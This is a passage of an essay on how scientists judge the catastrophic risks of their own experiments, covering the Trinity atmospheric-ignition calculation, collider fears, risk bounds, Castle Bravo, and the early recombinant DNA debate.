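# How scientists judge the catastrophic risks of their own experiments

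## What it means to judge the catastrophic risk of one's own experiment

A few scientific experiments have raised fears of a disaster far beyond the laboratory, such as a new epidemic or the destruction of the planet. Before each one went ahead, somebody had to judge whether the fear was justified. Usually the people who wanted to run the experiment made that judgment, because they understood it best. At the edge of a science, there may be hardly anyone else to ask. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, gives the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. In 2007 it set up a group to assess the safety of its new collider, and all five members were physicists from its own theory division.

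Four episodes supply most of what we know about how such judgments go.

From 1942, the physicists designing the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air and burn off the atmosphere. They judged the risk themselves, in secret, and exploded the bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, in the test code-named Trinity.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide which experiments could go ahead.

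In 1999 and again in 2008, people feared that collisions in a particle accelerator might create an object that could consume the Earth. The two accelerators were the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven on Long Island and CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and the laboratories chose the physicists who judged the risk.

In 2011 two teams of virologists reported bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, and critics feared that such a strain might escape and start a pandemic. A US government advisory board made up largely of life scientists assessed this work, which is an example of gain-of-function research, or experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

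Companies that build advanced AI models are now in a similar position, because they assess the dangers of their own products and have most of the relevant knowledge.

### Knowledge and stake

An insider is someone who works in the field whose experiment is being judged. Insiders usually know how the experiment works and also have a stake in its going ahead, such as a career, a grant or the wish to know the answer. An outsider has no such stake. An adjacent expert is an outsider with enough technical training to follow the insiders' argument and check it. Kent (2003), a Cambridge theorist with no part in the collider experiments, was one. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he checked the risk figures that physicists had published in defence of the experiments and found mistakes in the conclusions they had drawn from them.

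*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) divides expertise more finely. People with contributory expertise can add to the science itself, while people with interactional expertise can hold an interesting conversation with those who do. An adjacent expert needs at least interactional expertise, and a degree in some other science does not supply it. Collins and Evans class scientists outside their own specialism with the general public, because of a pattern they see in scientific disputes. The researchers at the centre keep hearing counter-arguments and stay unsure for a long time, while scientists one step removed get a shortened version from journals and colleagues and become certain first. An endorsement or an alarm from "the scientific community" may therefore be less informative than it seems.

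People without formal qualifications can also have expert knowledge. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive fallout settled on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and officials had to decide what to do about the sheep. The scientists were reluctant to take advice from the farmers, who knew how the animals lived and how rainwater behaved on the hills. Collins and Evans count those farmers as experts, but they don't give everyone's opinion equal weight, because only this small group had the relevant experience.

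*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) argues that the important question about physicists' stake in an experiment is whether they would tolerate a higher risk of catastrophe than the rest of humanity would. It finds that defenders of the LHC missed this when they asked, as they sometimes did, how physicists who love their children could support something that would destroy the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) gives an economic reason to expect physicists to tolerate more risk. The reason is moral hazard, the tendency to take on too much risk when one gets the benefit and others bear most of the harm. Its example is Mike Mullane, an astronaut who stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck during re-entry to enjoy the view, although his assigned seat was below, next to the escape hatch he was supposed to open in an emergency. He weighed his share of the danger against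 his own pleasure, while his crewmates bore the rest.

Scientists may also face social pressure. Samuel Goudsmit, who headed Brookhaven's physics department in the 1950s, wrote in 1957 that the laboratory should deny use of its accelerator to anyone whose temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good a physicist they were. Johnson infers that a Brookhaven physicist who lent any credence to a disaster scenario could expect to be penalized. One remark made four decades before RHIC is weak evidence for that inference. It makes the pressure plausible but doesn't measure it.

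The lay public mostly lacks the technical knowledge and has no stake in the work, yet it bears nearly all of the danger. This gives it a claim on the decision that doesn't depend on expertise. Collins and Evans separate this claim from the one based on expertise. They hold that scientists have both, as experts on the technical question and as ordinary citizens on the political one.

### Four tasks

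Judging a dangerous experiment involves at least four kinds of work: noticing that there is a hazard, working out how likely it is, checking that reasoning, and deciding what risk is acceptable and for whom. People who are good at one may be poor at another.

Noticing a possible catastrophe is the easiest step to overlook, since nobody calculates the odds of something nobody has thought of. Expertise can get in the way. When the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that a uranium nucleus might split, Enrico Fermi, one of the leading nuclear physicists, dismissed the idea, which turned out to be correct. Later Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed about whether splitting nuclei could set off a chain reaction. Johnson recounts that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would happen and taking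 precautions.

Fermi's habit suits a scientist who does not want to claim too much, while Szilard's suits a safety engineer. The philosopher Huw Price supports the second approach in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it, so the heavier burden of proof falls on whoever wants to dismiss a warning. Applied without limit, this rule would forbid almost everything, because anyone can invent a sufficiently awful scenario. Price concedes this and relies on the expertise of the people raising the concern, which makes it hard to do without insiders even at this first stage.

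Working out the likelihood depends even more on the scientists' knowledge. Checking their work requires that knowledge too, along with some distance from the work, which repeated reviews alone do not provide. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnets burst during a test because its designers had got a simple balance of forces wrong. Johnson reports that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the flaw. It endangered only the machine, but the reviewers had an easier question to answer than whether an experiment could end the world.

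Scientists and lawyers also disagree about how to check an experiment's risks properly. The American judge Richard Posner complained that the four physicists who reviewed RHIC had strong motives to see it run, and he wanted Congress to consider a federal board that could forbid such projects. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) replies respectfully but warily that having two camps argue for and against an experiment makes sense to a lawyer, but in a courtroom a side that cannot convince the jury loses even when it is right.

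Deciding what risk is acceptable is a different kind of task from the other three. In *The Nature of Risk Assessment* (1983), the US National Academies distinguished risk assessment from risk management for agencies that regulate toxic chemicals. Risk assessment identifies a hazard, relates the dose to the harm, measures people's exposure, and combines these into a description of the danger. Risk management is the choice of what to do about the danger, and it requires value judgments about how much risk is acceptable. The two are not perfectly separate, since assessors often have to choose between several scientifically plausible assumptions. Still, technical knowledge does not give scientists the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

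Arthur Compton knowingly decided for the people of Chicago how much danger they should bear. In 1942 he oversaw the building of the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field, and he knew that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster. He decided not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins, a legal scholar. Compton later explained that Hutchins could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong". Compton may have been right about that, given the war. But how much danger was acceptable was not a question in physics, and his training gave him no more right to answer it than Hutchins had.

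Kent makes the same complaint about the colliders sixty years later. He says the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratory's managers chose to consult, and he would like general agreement on the limits well before any experiment needs them. Ordinary regulation already uses such limits. Johnson notes that US agencies frequently intervene when a private company's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, but that the law lets agencies that run experiments decide for themselves what risk is acceptable.

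### Estimates, bounds and expected deaths

A risk estimate is a statement of how probable a catastrophe is. A risk bound is only an upper limit on that probability; the true value may be far lower, or zero. Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

One common way to bound a risk is to count the trials in which nothing went wrong. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/*n*. This is because, if the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it never occurs in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

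Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment that would kill 10 million people if it went wrong. One team multiplies the failure rates of all the safeguards and estimates the probability of disaster at one in a million, which gives 10 expected deaths. Another team ignores the safeguards and relies on the record of 30,000 comparable experiments without a disaster. This gives an upper bound of 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, and so at most 1,000 expected deaths. The two results are compatible because the second is only an upper bound, the lowest that the clean record can support on its own. After 300,000 clean runs, the bound would drop to 100 expected deaths, though the next experiment would be just as dangerous as before.

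A bound is easy to misuse, either by reading it as the actual risk or by taking comfort in any small number. Kent proposes asking whether you would go ahead if you knew that the probability equaled the bound. If you would not, the bound is not enough by itself, though it may still be part of a good case that includes other arguments.

Kent defends the conversion into expected deaths, which some people regard as a trick, using two ordinary principles of risk analysis: the loss of *N* lives is at least *N* times as bad as the loss of one, and a gamble is at least as bad as its average result. Together they imply that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million people is at least as bad as killing 10 people for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one of the principles. The measure omits some things, notably the benefits of the experiment and, in cases of extinction,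 the generations that would never live. Kent answers that benefits might justify a risk but cannot make it negligible.

### Why a safe outcome is weak evidence

People tend to rate a decision more highly when it turns out well. We may therefore overrate the insiders' judgment because the atmosphere did not burn in 1945 and the colliders have run for years. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. A replication with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations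 of Decision Quality* (2023), found the bias again.

Outcomes can sometimes hint at facts that only the decision-maker knew, and, as Baron and Hershey add, the outcomes of a series of similar decisions can reveal the odds, as drawing cards reveals the make-up of an unfamiliar deck. A first-of-its-kind experiment provides only one draw. If the true chance of destroying the world were one in 1,000, which almost anyone would call reckless, the experiment would still end safely 999 times out of 1,000. A safe ending is therefore almost as likely after a terrible decision as after a sound one. For disasters that would kill everyone, there is also a selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the evidence.

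People tend to misread the near-misses that ought to help them judge risk. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations count a failure averted by luck as a success, and so may feel safer after it.

Better evidence comes from failures that can be seen without a catastrophe. One kind is an argument error, a flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind a safety conclusion. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. This discovery didn't make the Earth any less safe, but it showed that the physicists' assurance was less reliable than it sounded.

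Insiders also make routine predictions about the same experiments, and the results soon show whether those were right. George Kistiakowsky, a physical chemist at Trinity, expected a yield of about 1 kiloton and stood in the open five miles away. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) gives later estimates of about 18 to 21 kilotons. One person's guess is little evidence of how well his colleagues predicted, but the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, on March 1, 1954, is a more serious case because the official prediction failed. The designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. As *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains, their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They had missed a hazard as well as misjudging the yield, and fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

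When an activity is repeated often enough, its record can test the risk estimate directly. The nuclear industry has sometimes claimed failure rates of one per million years of reactor operation. According to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022), the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had at least one incident. At the claimed rate, the expected number would be 0.015. The gap is wide, although the comparison is rough because such claims apply to particular designs and the record covers all designs.

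What people did with the warnings they received also matters. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals for the space shuttle *Challenger*, told their managers in a memo that the seals might fail catastrophically. The night before the launch in January 1986, they argued for hours against flying in the cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard. Price recalls that NASA's management told the inquiry it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the real figure near one in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. Everyone in the dispute was an insider, but the engineers knew the hardware, while the managers were trying to keep to a schedule.

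## A calculation from theory: could the first atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists who first worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had no hardware to inspect and no record of earlier explosions, so they could judge the danger only by calculating. They concluded that the air would not burn, and they were right. It is hard to say how firmly they had established this before they exploded the first bomb, because the only surviving full calculation dates from a year later.

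### Berkeley, 1942

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, brought a few theorists to Berkeley, California, to decide whether an atomic bomb was a reasonable prospect. Serber, who was there, recalls in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that they soon thought this question nearly settled and that everyone wanted to talk about something more interesting.

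An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller wanted to use the heat of such a bomb to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He then asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei fused, they would release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

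Hans Bethe, the leading authority on fusion in stars, took up the problem. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so two nitrogen nuclei can fuse only if they collide extremely hard. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, quoted in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding this "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller and Oppenheimer were both soon convinced.

By then Oppenheimer had already alarmed his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a long train journey, after which Compton drove Oppenheimer to his holiday house on a lake in Michigan, but Serber remembered a telephone call. Compton wrote in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer decided they needed further experiments to be sure the air was safe. Serber, however, thought the question had been open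 "only for a few hours" and that Oppenheimer's big mistake was to mention it at all. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's current account, Bethe came back after an hour and called the idea "rubbish".

Enrico Fermi may have been less sure than Bethe that ignition was impossible. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance, according to extracts on the blog Future and Cosmos (2018). Another 2018 post on the blog repeats a remark that Ellsberg got from someone else, in which Fermi called ignition a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at about ten percent. Bethe remembered that Fermi did not believe ignition would happen and offered bets on the end of the world at Trinity to relieve the tension. The ten percent figure is third-hand and sounds more like another of Fermi's jokes than a calculation.

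At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who had also been at Berkeley. They seem to have written a report in 1943, but it has not surfaced, and later accounts conflict about what they had proved by 1945. Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the Trinity test. David Hawkins agreed in the project's official history, which he wrote just after the war, that "science and common sense" had ruled out ignition. But he later told Ellsberg that theoretical calculation had not ruled it out before the test.

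Teller made the earliest comment in an October 1945 letter to Fermi. He assured Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air, but added that he thought the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller badly wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, and exaggerating the earlier uncertainty would have made his assurance more convincing. But he wrote only three months after Trinity and had worked on the problem himself, so his remark deserves at least as much weight as Bethe's recollection 46 years later.

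### The surviving calculation

On August 14, 1946, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They probably followed the wartime reasoning, though nobody can show how closely.

They started from the condition that a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. They calculated the gain and the loss at each temperature and compared them. Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers".

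They began with the energy that fusion would release. Nitrogen is the main ingredient of air, and its nuclei release far more energy when they react than those of oxygen or argon. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine in several ways. The three men assumed that every fusion released 17.7 MeV, the yield when the products are a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy suited to single nuclei.) One other combination would release more, but it is rare, and it gives off energy as gamma rays, which would not help keep the reaction going.

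Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also needed to know how often colliding nuclei would fuse. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen on nitrogen, so they used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10<sup>−24</sup> square centimetres), as if every pair that touched would fuse. In one version of the calculation they applied this figure even to slow collisions, where electrical repulsion would keep most nuclei apart, and in a second they reduced it for those collisions.

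The energy gained per second by each nitrogen nucleus is then

gain = ½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and ⟨*σv*⟩ is the cross section times the speed of collision, averaged over all the collisions at a given temperature. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Physicists often state very high temperatures in MeV too, and 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, with 2 barns, the formula gives a gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

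Hot air loses energy through its electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the surrounding electrons, which emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Trapping the X-rays in a larger volume of hot air would not help sustain the fusion, because filling that volume with radiation at the necessary temperature would take vastly more energy than fusion could supply. The three men calculated the rate of loss by working out how hot the electrons would be when they radiated energy as fast as they received it.

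"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". The reaction dies out as long as this ratio stays above 1. Fusion and X-ray emission both depend on pairs of particles meeting, so the density of the air cancels out and the ratio depends only on temperature. It is large at lower temperatures but falls to a minimum of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which the paper calls the "only disquieting feature" of its result. Hawkins's history gives a more reassuring factor of 60, at the lower temperature of 3 MeV.

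No bomb could have brought enough air anywhere near 10 MeV, where the safety margin was only a factor of 1.6. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before it stops. In a much smaller ball of hot air, most alpha particles would carry their energy out into the cold air beyond, so the bomb would have to heat a ball at least 57 metres in radius. At 10 MeV, the nuclei in such a ball would hold about a million times as much energy as the Trinity bomb released. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would go into heating the air this way, so the bomb would fall short by a factor of about a hundred million.

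They looked for ways around this limit. If fusion produced carbon and oxygen instead of alpha particles, the heavier fragments would stop sooner, and a ball about 7 metres in radius might be enough. That ball would still need thousands of times Trinity's energy, and the reaction would release less than 17.7 MeV, which would raise the safety factor. They also considered clouds of steam over the ocean, where hydrogen nuclei could react with nitrogen, and found no greater danger.

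They worried more about a hydrogen bomb because it would waste less of its energy as radiation. But to be dangerous, it would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a ball of air that large, the electrons would lose still more energy by colliding with particles of light. This effect helps protect the atmosphere, and Compton, who stayed the most worried about the atmosphere, had won the Nobel Prize for studying it.

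The argument from energy is stronger than the one from the safety factor because it hardly depends on nuclear theory. It requires only a count of the nuclei in a ball of air and a rough estimate of the bomb's yield, and an error of a factor of two, or even a hundred, would not have mattered. By contrast, if the true cross section had been twice the assumed 2 barns, the gain would have overtaken the loss at 10 MeV, leaving no safety margin there. Later experience also supports the conclusion that the atmosphere would not have ignited. Bethe pointed out that bomb designers found it very hard to ignite even liquid deuterium with a fission bomb, although deuterium fuses far more easily than nitrogen.

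Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were still cautious at the end of their report, which they wrote 13 months after Trinity. In their summary they called a chain reaction in air "impossible", but on the last page they wrote only that it was "unreasonable to expect" one. They allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had considered. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, they thought further work "highly desirable".

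### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from a 1959 article in *American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if calculation had shown a chance of more than about three in a million that the bomb would vaporize the Earth. By her account, the figure came out slightly lower, so the project continued.

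If Buck understood Compton correctly, Compton was giving both a limit on acceptable risk and an estimate of the risk just below that limit. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a figure. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two rates, not a probability. If the physics behind it is right, the chance of ignition is zero. Any remaining risk comes from the chance that the physics is wrong, and nobody at Los Alamos is known to have estimated that chance.

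In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the puzzle. Bethe replied through another physicist, Kurt Gottfried, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In the 1970s Bethe had instead said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the number, because he never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with the human race. Compton lived for three years after it appeared, so he had time to object, but his silence is only modest evidence.

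Whatever its origin, the limit was not cautious. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting any future generations. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But someone who meant that literally would not have accepted three chances in a million. Kent notes that the article seems to have caused no controversy among its readers.

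The number has changed in retelling. Horgan, summarizing Buck's article, gives the odds as slightly less than "one in three million", which is about one-ninth of three in one million. The physicist Max Tegmark has since used the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humanity will lose control of advanced AI. There is no sign that Compton's figure came from careful calculation, though the name suggests a tradition of it.

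### Later checks

In March 1946, as the US military prepared to explode an atomic bomb underwater in the Pacific, Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize that year for his work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he argued that even the best mind "has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen so far into new territory. To an outsider, he wrote, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He also feared that the public might turn against science altogether if it later found out how flimsy the safety argument had been.

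The director of Los Alamos forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. There is no clear sign that the letter changed the tests. Bethe published a short article that month, "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. LA-602 followed in August, about three weeks after the underwater explosion. Bridgman's letter may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their calculation, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

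Bridgman's point about imagination was sound, although he had not found a mistake and lacked the knowledge to look for one. The three men conceded much the same point when they allowed that the air might burn in some other way.

The missing measurements were made in the 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator early in the decade to measure how readily nitrogen fuses with nitrogen, and oxygen with oxygen. The weapons programme was then moving on to hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times as powerful as Trinity, and to tests in water, which is denser than air and full of hydrogen. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data were wanted. This secrecy had one advantage, because experimenters who did not know which result would be reassuring were unlikely to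 bias their measurements towards it. The measured cross section was smaller than the 2 barns assumed in LA-602, so the true safety factor is higher than 1.6.

Wiescher and Langanke say that ignition remained a concern throughout the test programme, but the accelerator doesn't prove that. Oak Ridge also measured the reactions that Teller needed for his hydrogen bomb, so it would have had good reason to study fusion even if nobody had still been worried about igniting the atmosphere.

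In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the question in the *Bulletin*. He described a runaway reaction in the air and the oceans, cited the figure from Buck's article and asked for someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe answered that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the government the same in a classified letter that mocked Dudley's physics. Dudley accepted some of the criticism but suggested that ordinary hydrogen in the sea might burn instead. The magazine's editor ended the exchange by pointing out that this reaction needs conditions like those inside the Sun.

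Dudley was wrong, and his critics had good reason to be impatient, but he did not have access to the best evidence. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the government did not declassify LA-602 until 1979. Until then, someone in Dudley's position could read Bethe's assurances and Buck's alarming number, but not the full calculation. Kent found the report freely available online when he began his paper, but Los Alamos had withdrawn it by 2003, which he attributed to security concerns after September 11, 2001.

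Dudley seems to have got his new calculation. In 1979, 34 years after Trinity, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* in a public journal. Weaver and Wood (1979) showed that no explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear detonation in the Earth's air or oceans. They also calculated how different the world would have to be for one to succeed. The ocean would need 20 times as much deuterium as it has, and igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons. This calculation is more useful than another verdict of "impossible", because a sceptic can see from it how far wrong the physics would have to be.

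### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos could also be badly wrong about fusion. The 1954 Castle Bravo test far exceeded its predicted yield because the designers had overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel, which was deuterium combined with two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses very easily with deuterium. The designers counted on that reaction but treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as inert. But the fastest neutrons in the bomb break up lithium-7 too, and each break-up produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause more reactions.

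LA-602 and the Bravo yield estimate both depended on a nuclear reaction that nobody had measured properly. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that theirs was as strong as it could be, because they wanted to show that even the worst case was safe. Bravo's designers wanted a best guess at the yield, and in effect set their reaction to zero. A best guess can be wrong in either direction, and doubling the yield was enough to make Bravo a disaster, whereas the ignition argument had room for an error of a factor of a million.

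Pessimistic assumptions only help with reactions that someone has thought of, however. The designers knew about lithium-7 and misjudged it, but LA-602 left out one reaction altogether. Wiescher and Langanke point out that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not consider what neutrons from a bomb would do to nitrogen in the air. This reaction releases far too little energy to set the air alight, but it turns some of the nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere worldwide.

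### Who knew

Very few people outside the project could have objected before Trinity. At least some government officials knew of the question. Serber says that it "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", and that officials kept noticing it and sending it back to the physicists. Future and Cosmos finds no record that the scientists ever informed a president. Ellsberg complained to The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the danger to life on Earth.

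The laboratory also had little outside review. In April 1943 Groves sent a committee of five to examine its programme, but two of them, John Van Vleck and Richard Tolman, had taken part in the Berkeley discussions where Teller raised the problem. Secrecy made such overlap hard to avoid, because almost everyone who could follow the calculation was already working on the bomb.

Among those who knew about the possibility, the fear lasted longest in people who had not done the calculation. James Conant, the chemist who advised Groves on science, watched the Trinity flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe told Horgan that this never crossed his mind. He was worried about whether the bomb would go off at all, and about the initiator, a small part he had helped design. He also said that Compton had never seen the calculations. This is the opposite of the pattern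 Collins and Evans describe, in which the researchers closest to a dispute stay unsure the longest. Their pattern comes from open controversies, in which critics keep the specialists under pressure. Here there were hardly any critics, and people just outside the group that did the calculations had heard about the danger but had not seen the work that addressed it.

The Germans may have told Hitler about the danger. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a nuclear chain reaction could be controlled, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the Earth turning into a glowing star. Ellsberg stresses the contrast with the American programme, which went ahead. But Inside Science points out that Germany gave up on the bomb largely for practical reasons. Also, Speer describes a question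 that Heisenberg had left open, whereas Bethe had worked on an answer. Still, on Speer's account, a politician heard about the danger while there was time to act on it. Americans who read the *Bulletin* learned of it from Bethe's short article eight months after Trinity, and the rest of the public learned of it mostly from Buck in 1959.

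## Deliberation: Asilomar, the Cambridge citizens' board and mirror bacteria

The physicists at Los Alamos could at least do a calculation, but the molecular biologists who began to worry about recombinant DNA in 1971 had no equation for the chance that an altered bacterium would start an epidemic, and hardly any measurements to put into one. They relied mainly on argument, first among themselves and later in front of a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

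### A student's experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Nobody knew whether it was dangerous to people. Millions of people had received early batches of polio vaccine that contained it and showed no sign of extra cancer, but nobody had yet followed them up thoroughly.

Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy SV40's genes inside *Escherichia coli*, an easily grown bacterium that lives in the human gut. If the virus did cause cancer in people, the bacteria might spread its genes from one person to another. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack objected to using "a bug that grows in your gut" and later called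 the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg at first saw no real danger in the work and hoped it would help to explain cancer. Mertz already had doubts about genetic engineering and told him she would drop the project. Berg then asked other scientists what they thought, and by the end of the year he had suspended the work. Pollack knew enough to see the problem because he worked with the same kinds of virus, but the experiment was not his and he had nothing to lose if Berg stopped.

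Other insiders were less cooperative. That August Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave a talk at Cold Spring Harbor about hybrids of SV40 and a common respiratory virus. The laboratory's director, James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA, wanted samples and, by Lewis's account, listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis thought the hybrids might be hazardous. He persuaded the NIH to share them only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, but several of them broke it.

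In January 1973 Berg arranged a meeting on the dangers of tumour viruses at Asilomar, two years before the famous conference there. Francis Black of Yale told the participants that the deaths of five or ten people might be justified by the lives that cancer research would save. Watson answered that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the work or in the fame it would bring. Around that time Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40 and found that every one had been exposed, though nobody had fallen ill. Many molecular biologists still drew up liquids by sucking on a glass tube plugged with cotton.

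### The moratorium

Splicing genes soon became much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* had taken up and copied the combined plasmid. Somebody at the talk called out that they could now combine any DNA.

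Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the scientists still there took about half an hour to agree on a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also voted to publish the letter, which brought the matter to people outside the profession.

The academy put Berg in charge of the study. By then other laboratories were asking for Cohen's plasmids, and some wanted them for the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. Berg told Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked". In April 1974 he and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Berg remembered one colleague, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

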